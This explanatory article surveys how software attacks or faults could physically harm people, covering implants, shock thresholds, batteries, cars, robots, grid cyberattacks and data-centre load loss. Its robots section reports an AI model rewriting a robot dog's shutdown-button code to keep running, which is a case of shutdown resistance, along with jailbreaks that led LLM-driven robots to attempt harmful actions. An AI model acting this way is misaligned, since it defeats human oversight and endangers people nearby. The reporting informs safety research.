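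Stimulators also balance each pulse by sending an equal amount of charge back in the opposite direction. Otherwise, charge would build up where the metal meets the tissue and drive chemical reactions that could corrode the electrode and injure nearby cells. Many circuits add a capacitor, which blocks direct current, so a software fault cannot leave a steady current flowing into the brain.

A safe fallback mode takes over if the main software fails. A pacemaker can return to simple, regular pacing, as Abbott's devices did during the update. Switching a device off is not always safe, because Parkinson's symptoms can return when stimulation stops, and a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill after some hours without insulin.

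### How much charge damages tissue

Engineers often judge the risk of tissue damage with the Shannon criterion, which the hearing researcher Robert Shannon published in 1992:

log D = k − log Q

Q is the charge, in microcoulombs (µC), delivered in one phase of a pulse, the part when current flows in one direction. D is that charge divided by the electrode's area, in µC/cm². The logarithms are base 10. A higher k means a greater risk of damage, and designers usually keep it below about 1.85.

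Take a stimulator that delivers 3 milliamperes for 90 microseconds through an electrode with an area of 0.06 cm²:

Q = 0.003 A × 0.00009 s = 0.27 µC

D = 0.27 µC ÷ 0.06 cm² = 4.5 µC/cm²

k = log (4.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.08

At the customary limit, D multiplied by Q is about 71, compared with 1.2 in this example. Increasing the charge per phase raises both D and Q, so with the same electrode, nearly eight times the charge would reach the limit.

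The criterion is a rough guide. Shannon based it on animal experiments that lasted hours, and the formula leaves out the pulse rate and the years of stimulation a patient may receive. A setting with a low k may still be unsafe for a particular person, and exceeding the limit does not necessarily cause immediate damage.

Stimulation too weak to damage tissue can still disturb mood or movement. In 1999, Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who became profoundly sad within seconds when doctors tested one of her electrode contacts. She cried and said she no longer wanted to live. The feelings disappeared less than 90 seconds after the doctors turned the stimulation off. Other patients have had slurred speech, tingling or involuntary movements. Most of these effects stop when a clinician corrects the setting, but a patient could fall or act on sudden despair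 before then. Because a cap that prevents tissue damage doesn't prevent all of these effects, clinicians also have to set narrower limits for each patient.

### Stimulation from outside the head

Some consumer and medical headsets pass a weak current, typically 1–2 milliamperes, between electrodes on the scalp. Much of it flows through the skin without reaching the brain. The field in the cortex is usually below 1 V/m, about a hundredth of the field in magnetic stimulation. This field can slightly change how readily neurons fire, but it does not normally make them fire by itself.

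In December 2025 the FDA approved Flow Neuroscience's headset for treating depression at home. Its electrodes need good contact with the skin, because poor contact can concentrate the current and cause burns. Wearable stimulators for pain relief or muscle training can act more strongly on nerves near the skin and make muscles contract, but they too work only while their pads are attached, and someone who feels an unwanted pulse can usually pull the pads off.

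Focused ultrasound uses pressure waves instead of electric current. High-intensity systems heat a small target until the tissue dies, and doctors already use them to treat tremor. Low-intensity ultrasound is meant to change how neurons behave without destroying them. Trials of it for psychiatric and neurological disorders were still under way in 2026. The risk of injury depends on the frequency, pulse length, heating and peak pressure, which can exceed 100,000 pascals.

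Doctors place the ultrasound source against the head with gel or water in between, because the boundary between air and skin reflects about 99.9% of the energy. The skull also weakens and distorts the beam. A phone on a table has neither a suitable source nor this contact, so no app could turn its speaker into a brain stimulator. But if software controls the strength and focus of the beam in purpose-built equipment, a fault or an attack could harm someone who is already in position for treatment.

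### What US law requires

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the US law that regulates medical devices. Schroder and colleagues note that the FDA's cybersecurity guidance for manufacturers had not been binding until then. The new section covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

A company that wants to sell such a device must show the FDA how it will find and fix security flaws after sale, including flaws that outside researchers report. It also needs processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure. Those processes must provide regular updates, and faster ones for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. The company must also list the device's software components, so the FDA can tell whether a newly discovered flaw in a widely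 used component might affect the device.

Critics point first to older devices, because the duties apply only to applications submitted since 29 March 2023. Schroder and colleagues cite product lifetimes of 10 to 30 years and note that many older devices cannot receive updates. In 2019, for example, the FDA warned that Medtronic could not adequately update some older MiniMed insulin pumps to fix a security flaw, and it advised patients to switch to other models. Replacing a pump is fairly simple, but replacing an implant may require surgery that is riskier than the flaw.

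Schroder and colleagues also complain that most regulators ask for a "best effort" at security without giving examples of strong authentication. This criticism applies less to the FDA, whose guidance discusses authentication in detail, though companies may choose other methods. Schroder and colleagues would make some protections mandatory, including encryption of data in transit and updates that do not require surgery.

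Another gap is that Section 524B applies when a company seeks permission to sell an implant, but not when it seeks permission to test one in people. In its guidance, the FDA asks for some security information before a trial, and an ethics board must also approve the study. But according to *Mind the gap*, most of these boards have no cybersecurity experts and may overlook the risk of someone hacking a brain implant. People in such trials, including Neuralink's participants, therefore depend heavily on the company's own precautions.

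## Can hacked devices shock, burn or strike people?

Implants can act directly on nerves and muscle because surgeons place the electrodes there. Other devices have to deliver current, heat or a blow from outside the body. Software in a car controls enough energy to kill someone, while software on a laptop has almost no way to shock its user.

### How much current is dangerous

An electric shock injures by driving current through the body. The usual reference on its effects is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60479. Most people feel nothing below about 0.5 milliamperes (mA, thousandths of an ampere) of mains current. Higher currents clench the muscles of the hand, so a person can't let go of what they are holding. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Electrical hazards* puts the threshold for this at about 10 mA. EMF-Portal's *background information for limit values* puts it at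 5 mA for currents lasting more than 6 seconds, a cautious figure that also covers people more sensitive than the average adult.

Stronger currents can stop the heart from pumping by causing ventricular fibrillation. According to EMF-Portal, this can happen from about 40 mA if the current flows for more than 2 seconds. Techniques de l'Ingénieur gives 30 mA for a 1-second shock and 500 mA for one lasting 30 milliseconds, so a very brief shock must be many times stronger to be as dangerous.

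The current equals the voltage divided by the body's resistance, I = V/R. Resistance depends on the voltage, the moisture of the skin, the area of contact and the path through the body. For dry skin and large areas of contact, typical IEC values from hand to hand are roughly 3,900 ohms at 25 volts of direct current (DC) and 1,200 ohms at about 225 volts of alternating current (AC). For a 20-volt laptop supply and 230-volt mains, this gives:

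20 V ÷ 3,900 Ω ≈ 0.005 A, or 5 mA

230 V ÷ 1,200 Ω ≈ 0.19 A, or 190 mA

The laptop figure is pessimistic because it assumes that someone grips both contacts of the supply with whole hands, while a fingertip on a small connector has a much higher resistance. The body also tolerates direct current better than mains current. Wet skin could lower the resistance to about 1,000 ohms and raise the current to 20 mA, which would be unpleasant but is unlikely to stop a heart.

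The mains figure of 190 mA is well into the lethal range if the current flows for a second. Many homes have a residual-current device, which compares the current flowing out with the current flowing back and disconnects the supply if they differ by about 30 mA, for example because some is flowing through a person to the ground. At 190 mA, it normally trips within 40 milliseconds, before fibrillation becomes likely. It does not protect someone who touches both the live and the neutral wire, because the current through their body then returns through the neutral wire and the device detects no difference.

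### Why firmware cannot put mains voltage on a laptop

A laptop charger converts mains voltage to about 20 volts using a transformer, which is two coils of wire with insulation between them. A magnetic field carries energy from one coil to the other, so no wire joins the mains to the laptop. The signal that regulates the output usually crosses back as light inside a sealed component. Firmware can change how fast the charger switches and, in some models, what voltage it supplies, but it cannot remove the insulation.

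The safety standard for such equipment, IEC 62368-1, requires this barrier. The text of its 2018 edition is available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Audio / Video, Information and Communication Technology Equipment* (2020). (The IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2023) is a newer edition.) Circuits that users can touch must have either two layers of protection between them and the mains or one reinforced layer that still works after a fault. The standard sorts electrical sources into three classes:

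| Class | Direct current | Alternating current up to 1,000 Hz | Who may be able to touch bare parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES1 | Up to 60 V or 2 mA | Up to 30 V or 0.5 mA | Anyone |
| ES2 | Up to 120 V or 25 mA | Up to 50 V or 5 mA | People whom an expert has instructed or supervises |
| ES3 | Above both ES2 limits | Above both ES2 limits | Skilled people only, with guards against accidental contact |

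A source stays in a class if either its voltage or its current is within that class's limit. These limits apply to voltages and currents that last 2 seconds or longer, and the standard sets separate limits for brief pulses and stored charge. The latest USB-C charging standard allows at most 48 volts, so even a charger that wrongly supplied that much would remain in the lowest class for shock.

People sometimes feel a faint tingle from a metal laptop while charging it. Many chargers have a small capacitor across the barrier to reduce radio interference, and it lets a tiny alternating current through. The current depends on the capacitor and the mains supply, so a program cannot turn it up. A stronger shock points to a damaged, wet or counterfeit charger, and the user should unplug it at the wall.

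Software might weaken the barrier by making a charger run hot for a long time. The standard therefore limits the temperature of insulation (to 100 °C for a common grade) and requires the equipment to stay safe after a single fault. A badly made charger may not meet these requirements, even if nobody has hacked it.

### Higher voltages in AI data centres

The computers that run large AI models are moving to higher voltages. NVIDIA, which makes most of their chips, distributes power inside its current racks (cabinets of computers) at 54 volts and is planning racks that draw a megawatt. Delivering a megawatt takes about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts, but 1,250 at 800 volts. Heat loss in a given conductor rises with the square of the current, so the higher voltage cuts that loss about 220-fold or allows much thinner conductors.

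According to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, the first 800-volt power racks were due in the second half of 2026, and larger units that supply a whole row were due in 2027. The racks stand next to the computers and convert the building's existing AC supply, so 800 volts DC will reach some older data centres too.

Graceport's *800 VDC Is Coming to Data Centers*, a blog post from a company that sells electrical safety equipment, assumes the body has a resistance of 1,000 ohms. A 48-volt supply would then drive 48 mA through a person, which the post describes as typically too little direct current to cause fibrillation, while an 800-volt supply would drive 800 mA, far beyond the lethal level. The equipment maker Flex points out that data centres already use 480 volts AC, which is about as hazardous, so the big change is for people who work inside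 the racks.

Another danger is arc flash, an explosive electrical discharge through air that can burn people who aren't touching the equipment. Direct-current arcs are harder to put out because the current doesn't drop to zero 100 or 120 times a second, as alternating current does. The risk in 800-volt DC systems will depend on their design (Uptime Institute, *800V DC arc flash risks will depend on design*, 2026), because an arc's energy depends on how much current the supply can deliver and how quickly a breaker cuts it off. Huntington and Tu, in the NVIDIA white paper *800 VDC Architecture*, say that conventional breakers may take up to about 20 milliseconds and electronic ones less than one. They expect the first systems to rely mainly on conventional breakers because electronic ones are not yet widely available.

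The people at risk are electricians, who work on the building's supply, and technicians, who install and replace racks. Huntington and Tu think people are most likely to come close to the 800-volt system where it connects to the rack. The cable there carries no power until the technician has pushed the plug fully in and locked it. Releasing the plug cuts the power before the lock opens.

An AI running on such a rack can change how much power the rack uses, but that does not expose anyone to a live conductor. If the AI could also access the breaker controls, it might interfere with protection that technicians rely on. Someone using a chatbot at home has no contact with the data centre's power supply.

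### Batteries and chargers

Fire is a more realistic danger than shock, because a lithium-ion battery stores energy and contains a flammable liquid. If overcharging or heat damages the thin layer between the battery's electrodes, the electrodes can short-circuit. The heat from the short circuit then sets off further reactions, which can spread from cell to cell.

The security researcher Charlie Miller investigated whether a remote attacker could blow up his laptop. *Battery Firmware Hacking* (Miller, 2011) describes how he rewrote the firmware of the main chip in Apple laptop batteries. Apple had protected the firmware only with the chip maker's default passwords. Miller could make the battery report false readings, which changed how much current it received. He warned that such changes might cause overheating or fire, but he did not try to start a fire.

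The battery also had protection outside the main chip. A separate chip would blow a fuse if any cell's voltage stayed above 4.45 volts for too long, and each cell had a thermal cut-off that would permanently disconnect it if it got too hot. These protections were not fully independent, because some settings in the main chip affected how other protective parts behaved. However, changing the firmware cannot repair a blown fuse, and the thermal cut-offs work without data from the main chip.

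In the Tom's Hardware interview *Charlie Miller On Hacked Batteries, Cloud Security, And The iPad*, Miller said "I can't blow up a battery", but he still didn't know whether a remote attacker could. Another researcher, Barnaby Jack, had studied the same batteries about a year earlier and had also failed to set his laptop on fire. Two failures on one type of battery do not prove that such an attack is impossible, but newspaper reports that Miller could make laptops explode were wrong.

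Protection that exists only in software is much weaker. In *Physical-Layer Signal Injection Attacks on EV Charging Ports* (2025), researchers built a battery controller from common parts and programmed it to stop charging at 40 °C. After they altered its settings, charging continued until the battery reached 56 °C. The battery did not catch fire, and the controller was a laboratory model without the layers of protection that a finished car might have. According to *Exploring Adversarial Threat Models in Cyber Physical Battery Systems* (2024), a fuse or switch typically guards against too much current, but protection against high voltage and temperature typically depends on measurements, which an attacker may be able to falsify.

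*DCeption* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a test on a real electric car. The researchers interfered with the messages between the car and a 50-kilowatt public charger so that energy kept flowing when it should have slowed. The charger ended the session about five seconds later, although the false messages were still arriving. The researchers concluded that it must have received some other signal from the car, which can also disconnect its own battery. They had chosen a charger no more powerful than the car was built for, so the test does not show what would happen with a stronger one.

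A fast charger sets its voltage by exchanging data with the phone. In 2020, Xuanwu Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, showed that an attacker could rewrite some chargers' firmware to supply too much voltage, a flaw it called BadPower. SC Magazine's *fast charging hacks can melt phones compromise firmware* reports that at least 18 of the 35 products tested had the flaw, and that an attacker could exploit 11 of them through a connected device such as a phone. The Independent's *BadPower attack can trick devices into setting themselves on fire* (2020) adds that some chargers cannot receive a fix because of the chips they use. The excess voltage could destroy a phone and perhaps burn someone holding it, although the reports describe damaged equipment and no injuries.

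An attacker wouldn't need such a trick with ovens and heaters, which are made to produce heat. In 2019 several owners of June smart ovens reported that their ovens had heated to about 200 °C during the night. The company blamed accidental taps in its phone app. A thermal cut-off can stop an oven from overheating, but not from switching on normally with something flammable inside.

### The exploding pagers

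On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, most of them used by members of the armed group Hezbollah. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. It looked to many people as if someone had hacked the batteries.

Israel arranged for Hezbollah to buy pagers whose battery packs concealed a small amount of PETN, a military explosive, and set them off with a radio message. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (2025), a paper on the attacks, lists several ways to tamper with a battery system, including through its firmware and its communications. Without explosives, such tampering can normally do no more than make a lithium battery overheat, burn or burst.

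A few grams of PETN release their energy within microseconds, which produces a shock wave, while a battery fire takes seconds or minutes. The laptop battery that Miller examined stored about 200,000 joules, several times as much energy as the PETN releases, but no software can make a battery's chemicals react as fast as PETN. An AI could in principle send the message that triggers a planted bomb, but people would first have to build the bomb and get the victim to carry it.

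### Cars

In July 2015 Miller and another researcher, Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* reporter who had agreed to the test, was driving it at about 110 km/h (70 mph). From Miller's house, they changed the air conditioning and the radio, then disabled the transmission, so the accelerator no longer worked. The car slowed down on a motorway with a lorry approaching from behind. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes, and the Jeep rolled into a ditch.

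The attack worked because the entertainment system had an internet connection and a path to the computers that controlled the transmission, brakes and steering. The researchers did not have to add any actuators because the car already had them. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software, and the mobile network operator blocked the route the researchers had used. Fiat Chrysler knew of no injuries from such an attack.

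A 2-tonne car at 110 km/h carries about a million joules of energy (½mv²). The engine has already supplied it, so an attacker only has to interfere with the steering or the brakes. The Jeep's computers accepted some of the most dangerous commands only at low speed. Miller and Valasek bypassed that restriction in 2016, but they needed a laptop plugged into the car. United Nations rules that apply in Europe and several other markets now require manufacturers to manage such security risks before they can sell a new car.

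Driving software, which is AI though not a chatbot, has also physically injured people without any attack. In March 2018 a test car driven by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The software failed to identify her correctly, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Volvo had built an emergency braking system into the car, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the driving software was in control. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over.

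### Robots

Industrial robots move heavy loads quickly and often cannot detect people. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017, mostly of workers struck by a stationary robot. Factories usually put such robots behind fences, with interlocks that stop the machine when someone opens the gate. Maintenance is dangerous because workers have to go inside the fence.

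Collaborative robots work next to people without a fence, so they have to be gentler. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, includes contact limits for them that ISO first published in 2016. A robot may press on a person's chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg, and on the face with up to 65 newtons. A brief knock may be twice as forceful on most parts of the body, but not on the head. The standard also limits pressure, because a blade can cut with very little force, so a robot that is safe with a rubber gripper may be unsafe with a knife.

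A 100 kg moving part of an industrial robot carries 200 joules of energy at 2 metres per second, while a 10 kg arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second carries about 0.3. A safety controller, separate from the program that plans the movements, normally enforces the limits. But in 2017 the security firm IOActive showed that an attacker on the same network could change the safety settings of one popular collaborative robot. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements.

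Developers now also use language models to direct robots. The model usually chooses an action, such as picking up a cup, and other software moves the motors. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University asked several models whether a robot should carry out harmful instructions. Every model approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and some approved waving a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers. The models are now old and gave only written answers, without controlling a physical robot, so the results show poor judgement more than an immediate danger.

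Safety training is also a weak barrier against a determined user. Robey and colleagues (2024) used manipulative prompts on three robot systems that ran on language models, including a robot dog that anyone could buy. They got all three to attempt every kind of harmful action on their list, such as driving into people.

Other tests suggest that the robots would often fail to carry out a complicated plan. In 2025 Andon Labs asked AI models to control a robot vacuum cleaner and help deliver butter in an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. But newer models may do much better, and even a clumsy robot can knock someone over.

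In 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave a language model control of a robot dog that had a software-based shutdown button. In some trials the model detected a person pressing the button and changed the code so that the robot would keep running. The robot was on a harmless patrol, and the task may have encouraged the model to finish no matter what. The model could do this only because it could edit the program behind the button, and it could not have edited a switch that cut the power to the motors.

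### Which devices are the most dangerous

The devices differ in how much energy software can control and in whether a separate part limits the harm. This table ranks them roughly from most to least dangerous. The figures are only meant to give a sense of scale.

| Device | What software can command | Separate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | Steering and braking of a car with about 1 million joules of energy | Partial, because the driver can intervene but software can affect the controls |
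| Large industrial robot | Hundreds of joules per movement | Fence and gate interlock, which protect people outside |
| Oven or heater | About 2,000 watts of heat | Thermal cut-off, which does not prevent an unwanted start |
| Electric car while charging | 50,000 watts or more into the battery | The car can disconnect its battery |
| Fast phone charger | Up to tens of watts, sometimes at the wrong voltage | Missing or inadequate in many of the chargers Tencent tested |
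| Laptop battery | Charging of a battery that stores about 200,000 joules | Fuse and thermal cut-offs |
| Collaborative robot | Less than 1 joule in a slow knock | Safety controller, if an attacker cannot change its settings |
| 800-volt computer rack | The rack's power consumption | Enclosures, breakers and a plug that is dead until locked |
| Laptop case | No shock beyond the usual faint tingle | Insulation between the mains and the case |

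A device's place in the table can change with how and where it is used. A large robot becomes more dangerous when a worker steps inside the fence around it, and a parked car with its engine off has no kinetic energy. Connecting an older machine to a network can also expose controls that its designers expected to be used only by someone standing next to it.

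## Can software damage power grids and industrial plant?

Power stations, substations and factories run on operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment. The equipment already has enough energy to cause damage, so an intruder only needs access to the controls. Attackers have used such access to cut power to hundreds of thousands of people and to wreck machines. AI data centres can also disturb a grid without any attack when thousands of chips change their power consumption at the same moment.

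### How software moves heavy equipment

A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that runs a machine. Many times a second, it reads sensors, compares the readings with target values and adjusts an actuator. If a turbine spins too fast, for example, the controller partly closes the steam valve. Operators watch the process on screens in a control room and can send the controller new target values.

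On a grid, the most important actuator is the circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt a very large current. A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a line. If a tree falls on the line, the relay opens the breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second. Operators can also open and close breakers remotely. At a Polish wind farm, they do this through a computer called a remote terminal unit, and the substation usually has no staff on site, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that handles cyberattacks in Poland.

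An intruder who opens a breaker cuts off the customers it supplies but leaves the equipment intact, so power can return as soon as someone closes the breaker. Damaging a machine is harder because the intruder has to push it beyond what its parts can withstand and get past whatever would normally prevent this, such as a relay, a mechanical valve or an operator who notices a strange noise.

### Machines that software has broken

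In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator in an experiment called the Aurora test. A generator has to turn in step with the grid it feeds. The engineers sent commands that disconnected the machine and reconnected it when it was out of step, so the grid forced its heavy rotor back into step. After several of these jolts, parts had broken off and smoke was pouring out. The test took about three minutes, including pauses to check the damage.

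The commands went through a protection relay, a device meant to keep a generator safe. But the engineers had full access to the equipment, and nobody was trying to stop them. Relays that block an out-of-step connection can prevent this damage, so a generator's vulnerability depends on whether its owner has installed them.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in June 2010, broke machines in a working plant. Its makers designed it for the Siemens controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, where thousands of tall, fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges separated one form of uranium from another. Stuxnet occasionally changed their speed while showing the operators recorded readings that looked normal. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 and early 2010, and outside analysts think Stuxnet was the likely cause. Iran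 replaced the centrifuges and continued to enrich uranium.

The worm also infected around 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. It caused no known physical damage beyond Natanz because it interfered with equipment only when it found the particular arrangement used there. Journalists and most researchers attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

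Two cases at steelworks are less well documented. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency reported in 2014 that hackers had prevented a blast furnace from shutting down properly, which caused massive damage. The agency did not name the plant. In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published a video of molten steel spilling and starting a fire in an Iranian steelworks. The workers had left the area shortly before, and the group claimed it had taken care not to hurt anyone.

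### The Ukrainian blackouts

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of operators' computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. The attackers also disabled equipment that the companies used for remote control, so crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The lines and transformers were unharmed, but the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

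A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time malware known as Industroyer sent the commands to the breakers at a single large substation, so nobody had to click through the operators' screens.

The security company Dragos later concluded from the code that the attackers wanted to cause lasting damage. They opened the breakers and also tried to disable protection relays, apparently expecting staff to restore power by hand on unprotected lines. That part of the attack failed because of a programming mistake. Even if it had worked, damage would have required a fault or an overload before the relays came back.

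In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of attacks that included both Ukrainian blackouts. Security researchers call the group Sandworm. Russia denies involvement.

### TRITON

In 2017, malware known as TRITON targeted the safety instrumented system at a Saudi petrochemical plant. This is a separate controller whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when conditions exceed a set limit. If the attackers had disabled it unnoticed, a later fault or a second act of sabotage could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas, endangering people nearby.

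Some of the safety controllers detected an error in their own operation and shut down part of the plant. Staff had blamed a similar shutdown in June on an equipment fault, but after another in August, investigators found the TRITON malware. The attack interrupted production but hurt nobody. The United States imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute over TRITON in 2020, and in 2022 it announced criminal charges against one of the institute's employees.

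### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the remote terminal units, in some cases by loading corrupted firmware. The grid operators could no longer monitor or control the sites, but the turbines and solar panels kept producing electricity. The attackers had enough access to interrupt production too. Losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time, according to CERT Polska. At the large heating plant, the attackers tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, on the plant's computers, but security software detected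 and blocked it.

The attackers did stop machinery at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they reached it from a wind farm through a private mobile data network that the two sites shared. The plant's link to that network still had its factory password. The attackers switched several controllers to stop mode, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment, and locked the controllers with a new password.

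The plant's managers first assumed that a contractor doing maintenance at the time had made a mistake. Staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups at about 7:30 a.m., more than two hours before the attackers left the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. But the resets erased the controllers' logs, and CERT Polska took more than three months to work out what had happened.

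Accounts differ on how close Poland came to disaster. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, likewise claims that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska's findings give less support to the claim that a blackout on that scale was close. Its figure of almost half a million refers to heat customers, and the wind and solar farms kept generating. Losing heat in that weather would still have been dangerous, and it is unclear how long the large plant could have kept running if the wiper had destroyed its computers.

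Investigators also disagree about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of the group Static Tundra, which analysts link to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Britain and the European Union also blamed Centre 16 in July 2026. The security companies ESET and Dragos had earlier attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). ESET named Sandworm, but CERT Polska considers the similarities to Sandworm's tools too general to identify the attacker.

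AI seems to have played a small part. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote most of the wiper script that the attackers used against the manufacturing company. The script destroyed files and did not control any machinery. This finding is evidence that attackers use AI to write code, but it doesn't show that an AI chose the targets or carried out the attack.

### What the attacks cost

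None of these operations was quick. The figures in this table are the best public estimates, and several are uncertain because the attackers erased their traces.

| Case | Time needed | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora test, 2007 | Minutes, after the engineers had set up the machine | Power engineers with full access to the equipment |
| Stuxnet | About six months of programming, according to the security company Symantec, as part of a longer operation | Five to ten core developers, plus detailed knowledge of the plant |
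| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months inside the companies' networks | A team that could operate three companies' control systems at once |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Probably months | Programmers who knew how grid equipment exchanges commands |
| TRITON, 2017 | About three years from the first intrusion into the company's network | Detailed knowledge of one make of safety controller |
| Poland, large heating plant | Up to nine months, if the same group was behind the first suspicious activity | Skill in taking over office networks |
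| Poland, smaller heating plant | 11 days | Familiarity with several makes of industrial equipment |

The smaller Polish plant took the attackers the least time, and they caused only a short outage there. They were somewhat lucky that the private network let any device connect to any other. CERT Polska says this misconfiguration was common in Poland and is probably widespread abroad, so other plants may be about as easy to reach.

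AI could cut the programming time considerably. It would help less with finding out how a particular plant works, which usually means stealing documents, watching the network or testing on the same type of equipment. Stuxnet's makers reportedly practised on real centrifuges. An AI agent already inside a plant's network could gather some of this information. Parts of the Polish attack already ran automatically, including a script that reset the network devices one after another.

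### Who was hurt

No death or injury has been publicly confirmed from any of the attacks on grids and industrial plants described here. Losing power or heat can still harm people, as blackouts with other causes show.

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze power stations and the equipment that supplied them with natural gas. Grid operators had to cut power to millions of homes, many of them for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds of them to cold. The power cuts did not cause all of these deaths, but some later estimates of the storm's death toll are much higher.

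On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, including those of three members of one family who died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. The voltage on the grid had risen too high, which made generators disconnect from it, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher.

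An attack that caused an outage as long as the one in Texas, in similar weather, would almost certainly kill people. The Ukrainian blackouts were much shorter. The closest case so far may be a cyberattack in Lviv, Ukraine, in January 2024, when malware interfered with a heating company's controllers and left more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for about two days in temperatures below freezing. No deaths were reported.

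The best-documented death linked to a cyberattack followed a June 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that analyses samples for several London hospitals. Criminals used ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations and other procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its review found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

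That makes the attack only part of the cause of the death. Such links are hard to establish. In 2020, German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had to go to a more distant hospital because of a ransomware attack in Düsseldorf. They concluded that she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

### How AI data centres disturb a grid

A grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. If customers suddenly use less, the surplus energy makes the generators spin faster. The large generators on a grid turn in step, so its frequency rises everywhere at once. The rate of change, before any controls act, is

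df/dt = ΔP × f ÷ (2 × H × S)

ΔP is the surplus power, f is the normal frequency and S is the total capacity of the spinning generators. H measures their inertia as the number of seconds their rotational energy could supply their full output.

Suppose a grid has 100 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of generators, runs at 60 Hz and has an H of 4 seconds. If it loses 1.5 GW of load, then

df/dt = 1.5 × 60 ÷ (2 × 4 × 100) ≈ 0.11 Hz per second.

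The generators in this example store 400 billion joules, and the surplus adds 1.5 billion joules in the first second, or about 0.4%. Energy grows with the square of speed, so the speed rises by only half that percentage, which is why the formula has a 2. At this rate the grid would take more than four seconds to reach 60.5 Hz, and automatic controls start to reduce the generators' output before then. But on a grid a tenth of the size, the same surplus would raise the frequency ten times as fast.

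A loss of this size has already happened. POWER Magazine reports that on the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects lines against surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Customers then disconnected about 1,500 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) of load within a short time, most of it at data centres in Northern Virginia. The grid's operators had not anticipated this, according to NS Energy.

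The fault, and repeated automatic attempts to switch the line back on, made the voltage dip several times, but the data centres never lost their supply. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over during a dip, and many stay on backup power after the third. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, calls this approach "3 strikes you're out" (NERC, 2025). The frequency peaked at only about 60.05 Hz because the grid that covers the eastern United States is several times larger than the one in the example.

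Voltage also rises when a large load disappears, because less power is flowing through the lines. This may be the more serious problem, since rising voltage brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids. Grids have long kept reserves for the sudden loss of a power station, but planning studies had not predicted the loss of so many customers at once (NERC, 2026).

Data-centre disconnections are getting bigger. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, recorded its largest on 22 July 2026. An earlier one, in February 2025, was about 1,500 MW. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes that NERC allows. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were too sensitive and that "we feel they are disconnecting too early".

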